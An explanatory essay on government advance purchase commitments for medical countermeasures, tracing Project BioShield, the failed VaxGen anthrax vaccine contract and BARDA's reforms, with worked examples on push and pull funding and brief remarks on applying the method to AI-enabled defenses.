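# Buying medical countermeasures in advance, and whether the same method could fund AI-enabled defenses

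## Why does nobody sell a defense against a threat that has not appeared?

A purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or that regulators have not approved. Governments and donors have used such promises for more than twenty years to get vaccines and drugs that had no commercial market. Congress set up Project BioShield in 2004 to guarantee a government market for treatments against terrorist weapons, and in 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion fund to buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. Recent proposals, most from 2025 and 2026, would extend the method to defenses that use artificial intelligence or protect against it.

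A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, antitoxin or diagnostic for use against a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat or a pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a slightly wider definition, and its *What are Medical Countermeasures?* also lists gloves, respirators and ventilators. The US government has bought a smallpox vaccine for people whose medical conditions rule out the standard one, and an antibody that treats anthrax, in case somebody releases smallpox or anthrax.

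An AI-enabled defense is a tool or system that uses AI, or guards against its misuse or failure, to prevent, detect or limit serious harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, describes one example, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for security flaws. It found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about. They were close to exploiting it, but defenders patched it first. Another example is a monitoring system that reads the genetic material in wastewater and uses AI to detect new pathogens.

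### Four reasons private supply falls short

Plenty of firms sell protection against things that have not happened yet, but an anthrax drug lacks three advantages that a product like a smoke alarm has. Fires are common enough for households to worry about them, the alarm protects the household that pays for it, and the maker has millions of customers, none of whom can dictate the price.

The obvious problem is revenue. If nobody releases anthrax, almost nobody needs an anthrax drug, and its maker has spent the development money for nothing. *The Project BioShield Act*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report, recounts drug-industry representatives' explanation that so few countermeasures existed after the 2001 attacks because the diseases occur too rarely for firms to see much point in spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that a new treatment costs. A government can create some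 demand before an attack by filling a stockpile, but it is then the only customer, as BARDA, the US office that funds countermeasure development, acknowledges for anthrax and smallpox. A developer cannot tell years ahead whether the government will buy, or at what price.

Many of the benefits also go to people who never pay. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, and a country that stops an outbreak at home spares every other country. Economists call something a public good when its benefits reach everyone and the seller cannot exclude people who did not pay. Software defenses can come very close to this. The patch for SQLite protects every organization that installs it, including those that would never have paid Google to look for the bug. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, adds that imitators compete away the returns on anything easy to copy. Patents give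 a new vaccine some protection from imitators, but a new use for an old generic drug has much less, and a clever way of prompting an AI model to find bugs may have hardly any.

The hold-up problem is a buyer's power to force the price down once the supplier has spent development money it cannot get back, which deters the supplier from starting. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models this as a two-period game. The firm first pays for research and a factory, and only then bargains over price with a donor who buys on behalf of a poor country. Because the firm cannot recover the research money either way, it does better to accept any price above the cost of making one more dose than to walk away. The donor knows this and pushes the price toward that cost. The firm expects this, so it builds too small a factory or skips the research altogether.

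This problem can arise without greed. The donor in the model is altruistic, and it wants a low price so that it can vaccinate more children this year. A patent doesn't help much, because it keeps out rival sellers but does nothing to limit the power of a single large buyer. The same problem affects any invention whose main customers are governments.

Governments may also limit the price a company can charge in an emergency. In October 2001, while anthrax letters were killing Americans, the US government wanted a large reserve of Cipro, an antibiotic under patent to the German firm Bayer. KFF Health News' *Bayer Agrees to Sell Cipro to Federal Government* reported at the time that Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, had threatened to override the patent unless the price came down. Bayer settled, and Thompson's department announced an order of 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from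 the $1.77 federal buyers had previously paid, with options on two further orders at 85 and 75 cents (HHS, 2001).

An analyst at Lehman Brothers warned that such threats would deter other companies from working on bioterrorism. The industry's trade association said the remarks set no precedent, but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Cases Reshape Drug Price Debate* found that they had emboldened countries seeking broader rights to override patents on AIDS drugs. Cipro is a fairly mild example of what a crisis does to prices. Bayer had an ordinary commercial market for the drug, and other antibiotics worked against the same strains, so the government had some bargaining power even without the threat. A company whose only product was an anthrax treatment would have had no other sales to rely on.

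### How large is the gap?

The best numbers come from COVID-19. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the capacity to make 3 billion vaccine courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course, when buyers were paying between $6 and $40. The estimate assumes that the pandemic cost $1 trillion a month, double the International Monetary Fund's figure for lost output, to allow for damage to health and education. The economists considered this assumption conservative.

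The $5,800 is the average value of the capacity to produce one course a year, with benefits counted over two years, so it is not quite the value of a single course. The earliest courses account for most of it. In the same model, raising capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year adds $2.4 trillion, or $2,400 per course. Another billion adds $989 per course if the factories open in April 2021 and $576 if they open in July. Nobody thinks a manufacturer should collect all of that value, but even the lowest of these figures is fourteen times the highest price anyone paid.

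*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) estimates that raising the vaccine capacity available in January 2021 from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society. But at $15 a dose, firms would have earned about $30 billion in extra revenue, and less than that in profit. A fixed price per dose also pays firms the same for delivery in January as in June, and they can often fill an order most cheaply by running a small factory for longer.

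All this happened during a pandemic, when governments were competing for doses. Before a threat appears, the firm has to multiply its $30 billion by the chance that the threat will come.

### Push funding, pull funding and the forms of commitment

Public or philanthropic money can make up the difference. Push funding pays for research or development work whether or not it succeeds, as a research grant does. Pull funding is a promise, made in advance, to pay only for a verified result.

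Push funding leaves the risk of failure with the funder, who also has to guess which firm deserves the money and watch how it is spent. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026) mentions a $60 million push-funded attempt by the US aid agency to develop a malaria vaccine that suffered from diversion of funds and theft. Pull funding attracts firms that believe they will succeed, because the others expect to lose money. It also shuts out firms that cannot finance years of work up front.

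Sayed and Snyder's preliminary, purely theoretical paper compares the cost of push and pull funding when firms know their own costs and odds of success but the funder knows neither. The cheapest scheme almost always includes some pull funding, and often some push as well. If the funder must choose one, push is cheaper when success must be nearly certain or when only a few firms could do the job. Pull is cheaper when many firms could try and a moderate chance of success is enough. The model assumes that contracts are enforceable and that the funder knows exactly which innovation it wants. The second assumption is hard to meet when the threat is unfamiliar.

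A purchase commitment can take several forms, and they divide the risks differently. (A prize and a capacity reservation stretch the word "purchase", but they compete for the same budgets.)

| Form | What the funder promises | Who bears the loss if development fails | Who bears the loss if the threat never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance purchase contract | To buy a product from one named supplier | The supplier, apart from any payments during development | The buyer |
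| Advance market commitment | To buy or subsidize the product of any supplier that meets a published specification | The suppliers | Mostly the suppliers, unless the buyer guarantees a quantity |
| Prize | A sum of money for achieving a stated result | The contestants | The sponsor |
| Capacity reservation | A fee for keeping production or response capacity ready | The buyer | The buyer |

Pfizer's COVID-19 deal with the US government was a pure advance purchase contract. As Kremer and colleagues describe it, the government agreed to pay $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the vaccine received approval or emergency authorization.

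An advance market commitment depends heavily on its specification, the written list of properties a product must have before the buyer pays. So does a prize, and Kremer and colleagues see the prize's main weakness as the possibility that a contestant can meet the written rules with something nobody wants to use. In an advance market commitment, the subsidy is paid only when a country chooses to order the product and pays a small share of the price itself, so a useless product that passes the technical test still earns nothing. The drawback is that the supplier must worry about orders as well as the science.

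Capacity reservation is at the other end of the table, close to push funding. Ahuja and colleagues prefer something like it for a pandemic already under way. Governments would pay most of the cost of building factories before the trials finish, and firms would risk enough of their own money to deter those with no realistic chance. Pfizer, which had a pull-only contract, did build capacity early at its own risk, but too little to supply the world in 2021. The same economists accept the classic case for pull funding when the research problem is hard and the budget is small, because a funder can estimate the cost of a discovery much less accurately than the cost of a factory.

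### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the logic easier to check. They ignore discounting, the practice of counting later money as worth less.

A company could develop a drug against an engineered virus. Development costs $100 million and succeeds with probability 0.4. If the drug works and the virus appears, sales will earn $600 million after production costs. The probability that the virus appears is 0.1. The company's expected income is

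0.4 × 0.1 × $600 million = $24 million

against a certain outlay of $100 million, so no firm invests. The virus would need a probability of about 0.42 before the company broke even.

Now a government guarantees $300 million, again net of production costs, for a working drug, whether or not the virus ever appears. Expected income becomes

0.4 × $300 million = $120 million

and a firm goes ahead. The probability of the virus has dropped out of the firm's calculation, because the government has taken that risk over. The firm still carries the risk that the drug fails, in which case the government pays nothing.

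The guaranteed payment can be a good deal for the government. Suppose the drug could prevent $10 billion of damage from the virus. Having it in stock is then worth 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion on average, more than three times the guaranteed payment.

The same numbers can illustrate the hold-up problem. Suppose there is no guarantee, but the virus is certain to arrive and the government is the only customer. At a margin of $600 million, the company expects $240 million and would invest. But once the drug exists, the government can bargain that margin down to, say, $200 million, which reduces the company's expected income to $80 million. The company foresees this and does not develop the drug. A guarantee solves the problem only to the extent that the company believes it. If the company sees a one-in-five chance that the government will not pay, its expected income under the guarantee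 falls from $120 million to $96 million, and it does not invest.

The size of the payment matters too. The company above would accept anything over $250 million, while a weaker firm with the same costs and a 0.2 chance of success needs more than $500 million. A government that wants both to try, and cannot tell them apart, has to offer each the higher sum. Its expected bill is then at least $300 million, compared with $200 million if it paid both firms' development costs directly. For this reason, Ahuja and colleagues prefer push funding when a buyer wants many firms to invest at once, including those with poor odds.

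IFP counts Operation Warp Speed, the US program that bought COVID-19 vaccines before they were approved, among the precedents for speeding up defenses against AI risks, though it concedes that general-purpose AI is a different kind of technology. The precedent holds only if purchase commitments in medicine produced countermeasures that nobody would otherwise have made and that worked when people needed them. AI-enabled defenses would also have to meet the conditions that made those commitments work, such as a product that a contract can describe years ahead and a buyer that suppliers trust to pay.

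## How did Project BioShield promise a market for products nobody else would buy?

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and thousands of others took antibiotics as a precaution. More would have died if antibiotics had not worked against that strain. The United States had no licensed vaccine for botulinum toxin, plague or many of the viruses related to Ebola, according to *Project BioShield*, a legislative history published by the Congressional Research Service in August 2004.

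In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush proposed that the government promise to buy countermeasures that companies had not yet finished developing. Private investors would then pay for the development. The Senate voted 99 to 0 for the *Project BioShield Act of 2004*, the House voted 414 to 2, and Bush signed it on July 21, 2004.

### Ten years of money

Congress had already set the money aside in an October 2003 appropriations law, which provided $5.593 billion for fiscal years 2004 to 2013. The 2004 Act turned that account into the Special Reserve Fund. The government could commit no more than $890 million in the first year and no more than $3.418 billion by the end of fiscal 2008. The last $2.175 billion became available in fiscal 2009, and unspent money carried over until 2013. Officials could use the fund only for purchases from suppliers, not for salaries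 or research grants.

Congress funds most US programs a year at a time. A company that needs eight years to develop a vaccine would have to trust Congress to include money for it in a series of future budgets. With an advance appropriation, the money stays in the account unless a later Congress votes to take it away.

The Bush administration had wanted a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit that the president could spend at his discretion. It expected to spend about $5.6 billion over the ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office expected $8.1 billion. Some legislators objected to giving up control of so much money. Donna Christensen complained of open-ended funding and an attempt to bypass congressional oversight at a May 2003 session, recorded in the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's *Hearing on BioShield* (2004). Congress settled on the fixed sum.

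Congress could still take money back, and it did so twice in the first two years through across-the-board budget cuts. The cuts came to only $25 million, as the Congressional Research Service calculated in a June 2007 report that is also called *Project BioShield*. (After the first ten years, Congress moved to shorter funding.)

A more serious weakness was that the fund promised money to the field as a whole but none to any particular product. Robert Kadlec, a former staff director of the Senate's bioterrorism subcommittee, wrote in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (2013) that the law guaranteed the total but did not clarify what the government would buy or how much of it. At the 2003 hearing, Jim Turner, the committee's senior Democrat, cited a Pentagon advisory board's list of 67 vaccines, drugs and diagnostics that the country needed against biological attack, of which it had two.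 Split evenly among the other 65, the fund would have provided about $86 million for each, and Turner said a single new vaccine could cost $800 million or more to develop. Diagnostics cost far less, but the fund could have rewarded only a fraction of the list.

### From a threat to a payment

A purchase had to pass through two departments and the White House. The Act and the 2007 Congressional Research Service report give this sequence:

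1. The Department of Homeland Security determined that an agent, such as anthrax, was a material threat, meaning that it endangered the US population enough to affect national security.
2. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) estimated what an attack would do to public health and decided whether the country needed a countermeasure that it did not already have.
3. If no suitable product existed, the two departments could ask the president to approve a public call for one. The call included a specification with an estimated quantity and price and the minimum safety and effectiveness.
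4. HHS chose a product after working out how much the stockpile needed, whether a supplier could deliver it within eight years, and whether it lacked a significant commercial market.
5. The two departments recommended the purchase to the president, who had delegated the decision to his budget director. They also had to notify Congress of each approval.
6. HHS negotiated a contract for a set quantity at a set price.
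7. The supplier delivered the product to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medicines, and HHS paid.

In the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *Crossing the Valley of Death* (2005), John Vitko of the Department of Homeland Security explained how the department made a material threat finding. Intelligence analysts reported what they knew of terrorists' plans and abilities. Scientists separately judged whether a terrorist could obtain, produce and spread a given agent, because a threat could exist even if there was no intelligence about it. The department then built a plausible attack scenario and estimated how many people it would expose. Vitko admitted that some key inputs, such as the smallest dose that would make a person ill, were uncertain by a factor of ten to a hundred.

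The department had made four of these findings by 2005, for anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiological or nuclear devices, and it made nine more in September 2006. A finding did not rank the threat against others or oblige the government to buy anything.

The public call for a product committed the two departments only to recommend buying the first product that met the conditions. A developer had no binding promise until HHS signed a contract, so BioShield worked through advance purchase contracts with named suppliers. In four of BioShield's first eight solicitations, HHS approached a single company without open competition.

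An early Senate version of the BioShield bill would have excluded any product with a significant commercial market. The Pink Sheet's *Project BioShield* reported that drug companies were concerned about such a restriction. It would have ruled out a new antibiotic that worked against many infections, which the stockpile needed and hospitals would also have bought. The final Act only required HHS to consider whether a commercial market existed, so Kadlec's description of BioShield as limited to products without one is too strong.

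### Early contracts, late payment

HHS could sign a contract years before the FDA licensed the product. It needed enough data from the laboratory or from patients to reasonably conclude that the product would qualify for approval within eight years. It could also buy an unlicensed product for the stockpile at a discount, then pay the supplier an additional amount per dose once the FDA licensed it. The supplier had to seek approval on an agreed timetable unless HHS waived the requirement.

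The payment terms were much less generous. HHS could pay nothing until the supplier had delivered an acceptable part of the order. The one exception was an advance of up to 10 percent of the contract, if HHS judged it necessary for the project to succeed, and a supplier that failed to perform had to pay the advance back. (Congress relaxed these terms in 2006.)

Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company in Maryland, won a $165.2 million contract in June 2006 for 20,000 doses of ABthrax, an antibody that blocks a toxin made by anthrax bacteria. Under the original rules, it could have received at most $16.5 million before delivery, which it expected to finish in 2008. Until then, it would have had to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

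The Congressional Research Service describes this as protecting companies against market risk, the chance that nobody buys a finished product, but not against development risk, the chance that the product fails. Kadlec estimates that even at the 50 largest drug companies, a candidate has a one-in-six chance of proving safe and effective in all three phases of human trials. Because the price was fixed, a company also had to estimate all its remaining development costs before it signed.

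The Act gave suppliers some reason to deliver quickly despite the fixed price. When HHS contracted with several suppliers for the same product, it could promise a premium to those that delivered a set portion first.

### Emergency use and lawsuits

Because nobody can ethically expose volunteers to anthrax to test a drug, developers had to rely largely on animal tests, and they could not be sure what the FDA would accept. The 2004 Act gave them a second route by letting the health secretary authorize an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, once the government had declared an emergency. The secretary had to conclude that the agent could cause serious or life-threatening disease, that the product might reasonably be expected to work, that its benefits outweighed its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative was available.

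A significant potential for an attack was enough to justify declaring an emergency, although each declaration expired after a year unless the secretary renewed it. The government could therefore use a supplier's product, and so had reason to buy it, before the FDA had approved it. Pfizer's COVID-19 contract later relied on the same route.

The Act did not settle who would pay if a countermeasure injured people. In an emergency the government might give a new vaccine to millions of healthy people within weeks, and even a rare side effect could then lead to many lawsuits. Frank Rapoport, a lawyer for drug companies seeking government contracts, told Agres in *Companies On the Fence About Biodefense* that large drug companies had so far stayed out of BioShield for fear of being sued. Many in the industry thought the Act had not gone far enough, according to ASIS International's *drug companies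 gain from bioshield ii* (2006), and in 2005 legislators introduced a second bill, nicknamed BioShield II.

Congress addressed the risk of lawsuits in December 2005 with the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act. If the health secretary issues a declaration that covers a countermeasure, its maker is immune from most injury claims, except those for willful misconduct, and injured people can apply to a federal compensation fund. An article from the law firm Hogan Lovells calls these protections targeted and discusses their possible limitations. An obvious limitation is that a company that starts work years before an emergency has to trust that a declaration will follow.

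### Who came forward

The promise attracted some private money. Hollis-Eden Pharmaceuticals, a San Diego company, was developing a drug for radiation sickness when Bush gave his 2003 speech. A company executive recalled in Government Executive's *Playing the Piper* (2007) that bankers then approached the company offering to fund it. Human Genome Sciences had developed ABthrax with private funds. Its chief executive told the House committee in May 2003 that the drug was ready for human safety trials but that the company needed a federal commitment to go further. The company waited three years for its contract.

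By June 2007 HHS had awarded contracts worth $2.33 billion to seven companies.

| Company | Product | Contract value | Did it need further development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaxGen | New anthrax vaccine | $877.5 million (cancelled December 2006) | Yes |
| Cangene | Botulinum antitoxin and an anthrax antibody treatment | $506.4 million | Yes |
| Bavarian Nordic | Safer smallpox vaccine | $500.0 million | Yes |
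| Emergent BioSolutions | Existing anthrax vaccine | $242.7 million | No |
| Human Genome Sciences | ABthrax | $165.2 million | Yes |
| Akorn | Drugs that clear radioactive particles from the body | $21.9 million | No |
| Fleming & Company | Liquid potassium iodide for children | $17.5 million | No |

About 12 percent of the money went to products that were already finished. The Congressional Research Service could not see why HHS had bought those through BioShield when it had an ordinary process for stocking the reserve.

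None of the seven was a large pharmaceutical company. Government Executive reported that the big companies BioShield was meant to attract "never appeared." Jeffrey Runge of the Department of Homeland Security told Congress much the same in April 2007, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Medical Sector Yet to Back BioShield, Official Says* (2007).

Some people had expected this. Roy Vagelos, a former chief executive of Merck, wrote to Turner in 2003 that BioShield was worth trying but would not produce a reliable stream of countermeasures. C. J. Peters, a virologist at the University of Texas, told the same hearing that the financial incentive was too small for the large companies. He had seen no interest from them in more than 30 years of work on biodefense and new infections, and he did not blame them, because they had to answer to shareholders.

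A venture capital representative told BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, that the government's 2001 deal for Cipro had ruined the drug's market because every other buyer then wanted the government's price. Another speaker quoted by BioWorld said that successful companies expected that if the government paid for research, it would also set the price and own the patent. He said that small companies that had never brought a product to market were easy to recruit because they had few other sources of capital, but that relying on them alone would be very risky.

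By 2007 the two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. HHS officials blamed the original Act, because fixed prices and payment on delivery left companies with too much risk. Mark McClellan, who had helped design BioShield as head of the FDA, thought the reward at the end was neither large nor certain enough. He blamed yearly appropriations, which is odd because BioShield already had ten years of funding. But the fund guaranteed nothing to a company without a contract, and Hollis-Eden never got one. It spent $85 million on its radiation drug and waited through several rounds of requests from HHS, which cancelled the purchase in March 2007 because no company's candidate was far enough along. The drug also had to be given within four hours of exposure, and officials doubted they could get it to patients in time. The company answered that cities or households could stock it. A clear specification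 in 2004 could have settled that question before the company spent most of the money.

Payment on delivery probably explains why small companies struggled. It explains the absence of large ones less well, because they routinely develop ordinary drugs at their own expense and earn nothing until they sell them. Fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation either, since large companies were still absent eighteen months after Congress limited their liability, though that is a short time in drug development. The size and uncertainty of the reward fit their behavior better. Congress nevertheless acted mainly on HHS's diagnosis, and the 2006 reform allowed the government to pay companies during development.

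## Why did the first large BioShield contract fail, and what did BARDA change?

The first BioShield contract was also the largest. In November 2004 HHS promised VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. HHS cancelled the contract two years later, having received no vaccine. Because BioShield paid on delivery, HHS had paid nothing under the contract.

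The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, which the military gave to its troops. It required six doses over 18 months, then a booster every year, and some soldiers refused it because of reported side effects. In the late 1980s, Defense Department researchers had found that a single purified anthrax protein, recombinant protective antigen (rPA), could protect animals with fewer doses. HHS hoped an rPA vaccine would protect people with three doses.

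### Development money, then a purchase

The first money was push funding from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds early research. NIAID hired both VaxGen and a British company, Avecia, because it knew that one of them might fail. It gave each company a contract in 2002 and a second a year later, and reimbursed their costs. The first contract paid VaxGen for a small safety trial and a plan for making 25 million doses. The second paid it to make 3 to 5 million doses to commercial standards, find the best dose in a larger (phase 2) trial, and test how long the vaccine kept its strength. NIAID paid VaxGen about $100 million in total, and HHS paid another $15 million for security at its plant, according to Miller's *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract*.

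HHS called for bids in March 2004 and chose VaxGen from four manufacturers without waiting for the company's test results. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years, at an average price of $11.70 per dose. When VaxGen signed, it had not finished the stability tests under its first NIAID contract and was at least a year away from finishing the phase 2 trials under its second.

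In the spring of 2005, VaxGen discovered that an aluminum compound it had added to strengthen the vaccine was weakening it. The vaccine lost its potency within a few months, which would have made it useless in a stockpile. The company said in March 2006 that the vaccine's protein reacted with the compound, but nine months later its spokesman told Miller that the protein had too little affinity for the compound. The change of explanation may mean that VaxGen did not yet fully understand the problem.

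CIDRAP News' *New anthrax vaccine for US stockpile to be delayed* (2006) reports that HHS then extended the deadline for the first deliveries to November 2008, but required an animal study and another phase 2 trial without offering extra money. VaxGen's president called paying for the extra studies "the greatest challenge we have faced."

HHS gave VaxGen until December 18, 2006 to start its anthrax vaccine trial. On November 3 the FDA blocked the trial because VaxGen's data did not show that the vaccine would stay potent until the trial ended. VaxGen presented more data on December 13, but the FDA still found too little evidence of stability, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). HHS terminated the contract for default on December 19.

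A default could have left VaxGen liable for the extra cost of buying a similar vaccine elsewhere. HHS gave up that claim in an April 2007 settlement, and NIAID paid the company $11 million under the 2003 development contract. VaxGen stopped work on the vaccine in May. A year later it sold the vaccine to Emergent BioSolutions, the maker of BioThrax, for $2 million, plus up to $8 million in later payments and a share of any sales (CIDRAP News, 2008). Developing the vaccine had cost more than $175 million, a figure that may include the NIAID money.

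### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, published its account of the contract's failure in October 2007. It interviewed both sides and consulted experts in vaccine manufacturing.

GAO's main finding was that HHS had bought the vaccine too early. An HHS official put the chance of success at the time of the award at 80 to 90 percent, while a VaxGen official put it at 10 to 15 percent. HHS had no objective scale for measuring a product's maturity. When it later applied one, the vaccine received a rating that industry experts associate with another five to eight years of work and a 30 percent chance of success.

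The contract's expected value to VaxGen was at least $702 million using the HHS official's odds, but $88 million to $132 million using the company's odds, before subtracting the cost of making 75 million doses. Hindsight may have influenced both estimates, because GAO did its interviews after the contract had failed. HHS pointed out that VaxGen's plans at the time of the award had projected success.

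Pull funding is supposed to keep out firms that expect to fail, but if VaxGen's estimate was honest, the contract did not do so. Company officials told GAO that they had counted on HHS to be flexible about the timetable. A company that expects to renegotiate has less reason to turn down a contract with a deadline it cannot meet.

The deadline was very hard to meet. Industry experts told GAO that going from early safety trials to full delivery in two years was nearly impossible for any company, and NIAID officials also thought the purchase was premature. HHS replied that it had felt great urgency after the 2001 attacks, and that companies it consulted in 2003 had indicated the timetable was achievable. But the award came three years after the attacks, and companies hoping to win a large contract had little reason to tell HHS its schedule was unrealistic.

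The requirements were also unclear. Under the contract, doctors would give the vaccine under a "contingency use" protocol for experimental products, a term FDA officials told GAO they did not use. The rules for experimental products required written consent from every recipient, which is impractical when millions of people need a vaccine within days. The BioShield Act's emergency authorization relaxed that rule, but the FDA could then ask for more testing beforehand.

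In June 2005, seven months after the award, the FDA first explained what evidence it would generally want for an emergency authorization. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30 percent of the way to a license, but it read the new guidance as requiring 85 to 90 percent. VaxGen said the extra testing would require significant additional resources.

HHS blamed VaxGen for waiting until December 2005 to ask the FDA what data it needed. HHS also argued that nobody can know the exact regulatory requirements for a vaccine that may be eight years from approval. GAO agreed with the second point but criticized HHS for setting a fixed price and a two-year deadline despite that uncertainty. GAO's criticism seems right, because a fixed price works when the supplier can estimate its costs, and VaxGen could not estimate the cost of tests that the FDA had not yet described.

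GAO and HHS also disagreed about whether the purchase had reduced VaxGen's development funding. After the award, NIAID cancelled several later stages of its own contract with VaxGen to pay for earlier ones that the company was struggling to finish. GAO concluded that NIAID's funding had largely stopped, but HHS denied that the purchase had displaced it.

Finally, GAO thought VaxGen was too small for the job. Its staff never exceeded 120, and its chief scientific officer left during critical trials. A large manufacturer could have assigned a whole department to the stability problem, but VaxGen could spare only a few scientists. VaxGen asked for the advance payment that the law allowed, up to $87.75 million, and HHS refused.

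VaxGen said in April 2007 that it expected to have about $91 million in cash and investments after the settlement. But the FDA estimates that developing a vaccine from start to finish costs at least $500 million. VaxGen had already done part of that work, though it still had to pay for large trials and production.

### Could more support have saved the vaccine?

VaxGen's spokesman told Palmer, in *Government scraps anthrax vaccine contract*, that the company could have solved the problem and delivered the vaccine with "the appropriate commitment" from the government.

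A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarized in CIDRAP News' *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007), gave some support to the claim that lobbying contributed to the contract's failure. Emergent saw the contract as a threat to its existence and paid 52 lobbyists $5.29 million between 2004 and June 2007. The lobbyists argued that civilians had no vaccine stockpile and that VaxGen had not proved it could deliver one. Officials who had once backed VaxGen stopped helping it. Noreen Hynes, who ran the office that oversaw BioShield purchases, said she had sought permission to pay VaxGen an advance and that officials "at the highest level" had refused. Phillip Russell, a vaccine scientist and former biodefense official, thought VaxGen would probably have fixed the vaccine with a little more time. HHS said it had cancelled the contract because of poor performance.

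Lobbying may well explain why HHS refused the advance, but not why the FDA objected, since that objection rested on VaxGen's own data. VaxGen had also claimed before to have solved the stability problem. In early 2006 it reported a vaccine with "greatly improved stability" and still expected to have doses ready for delivery by the end of that year. The FDA blocked the trial about eight months later. In May 2007 VaxGen (2007) again reported greatly improved stability, this time in several new formulations.

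It is also unclear whether VaxGen would have used outside help. NIAID told GAO that it had offered to pay for technical experts and that the company declined. VaxGen said that NIAID had refused to fund the work an expert panel recommended.

The later history of rPA vaccines is better evidence than either side's account. In 2008 HHS asked for bids on 25 million doses, this time specifying a shelf life of at least two years. Emergent bid, reportedly with VaxGen's vaccine, and so did PharmAthene, which had bought Avecia's biodefense business. CIDRAP News' *NEWS SCAN* (2009) reported that BARDA cancelled the purchase in December 2009 because its technical panel had concluded that no bidder could get a license within eight years. So three years after VaxGen lost its contract, its vaccine was apparently still a long way from approval, even with a more experienced company in charge.

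In 2006, the rival product used the same protein but had shown no sign of instability. A NIAID official told Miller that scientists cannot predict which formulation will work. The FDA blocked PharmAthene's rPA vaccine, SparVax, from phase 2 trials in 2012 and lifted the hold after seeing more stability data. It blocked the next trial late in 2013, according to BioCentury's *PharmAthene, Siga, U.S. Department of Health and Human Services infectious news*.

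South Korea approved the world's first recombinant anthrax vaccine in April 2025. Its maker, GC Biopharma, says it overcame the stability problem (BioSpectrum Asia, *Korea's GC Biopharma receives regulatory approval for world's first recombinant anthrax vaccine*, 2025). Russell was therefore right that the problem could be solved, but there is little evidence that VaxGen needed only a little more time. An advance payment in 2005 might have let VaxGen test several formulations at once, though it would still have been very unlikely to meet even the extended deadline.

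VaxGen's failure shows only that a purchase promise alone was not enough to get an immature product from a thinly financed firm to delivery. Emergent had delivered more than 8 million doses of BioThrax to HHS under the same program by the time VaxGen lost its contract, but Emergent had a finished product and a working factory.

### What the 2006 Act changed

President Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act on the day HHS cancelled VaxGen's contract. The Act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) inside HHS to help companies get through the period between winning a BioShield contract and getting paid. Biotechnology companies called this period "the valley of death," according to CIDRAP News' *VaxGen stops work on anthrax vaccine, seeks partner* (2007).

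BARDA could pay directly for advanced development, the costly stage between promising research and an approved product that can be manufactured. This stage includes large trials, stability tests and the move from laboratory batches to factory production. BARDA could fund products that were not yet ready for a BioShield contract, so HHS no longer had to buy a vaccine to support its later development.

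The Act also let HHS pay a company part of a BioShield contract's price each time the company completed an agreed step, such as starting a trial. These milestone payments could total up to half the price before delivery. VaxGen could in principle have collected up to $438.75 million this way.

Milestone payments alone would probably not have saved the contract. A company receives them when it reaches the next step, and VaxGen could not start its trial because it had not solved the stability problem. It needed money to work on that problem, and a development contract can cover that kind of expense.

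A new countermeasure now typically starts with NIAID, which pays for early research and small trials but isn't responsible for turning the results into a marketable product. BARDA then pays for advanced development of the promising candidates. It doesn't promise to buy a candidate at this stage, and it can stop funding one that runs into trouble. If a candidate looks likely to win approval within ten years (the limit was eight until Congress extended it in 2013), HHS can sign a BioShield contract with milestone payments. The company then delivers the product to the stockpile, sometimes before it is licensed, and keeps working toward FDA approval. HHS also began requiring bidders to show that they had discussed the regulatory requirements with the FDA early on, which VaxGen had not done.

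In 2009, BARDA cancelled the rPA purchase and invited companies to apply for development money instead. Its director, Robin Robinson, said the planned contract would have exposed companies to an undue risk of failure. BARDA later funded SparVax but ended part of that contract in April 2014, according to PharmAthene (2014). In 2016, Emergent received a five-year, $198.7 million contract to develop NuThrax, a vaccine that might work in two doses, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Next-Generation Anthrax Vaccine Supported* (2016). The public pays when such a product fails, but the government can learn whether it works before promising to buy millions of doses.

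### When should the government share the cost?

A government that combines push and pull funding can offer a smaller guarantee. The invented drug from the first section costs $100 million to develop and succeeds with probability 0.4, so the company needs a guarantee of at least $250 million. If the government pays half of the development cost, the company risks only $50 million and needs a guarantee of at least $125 million.

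| | Guarantee only | Government pays half of development |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own outlay | $100 million | $50 million |
| Smallest sufficient guarantee | $250 million | $125 million |
| Public spending if the drug works | $250 million | $175 million |
| Public spending if the drug fails | Nothing | $50 million |
| Expected public spending | $100 million | $100 million |

On average, the government spends the same amount either way, because it pays $75 million less when the drug works and $50 million more when it fails, and failure is more likely. If the company could easily raise the full $100 million, and its investors were content to break even on average, the government would gain nothing by taking on this loss.

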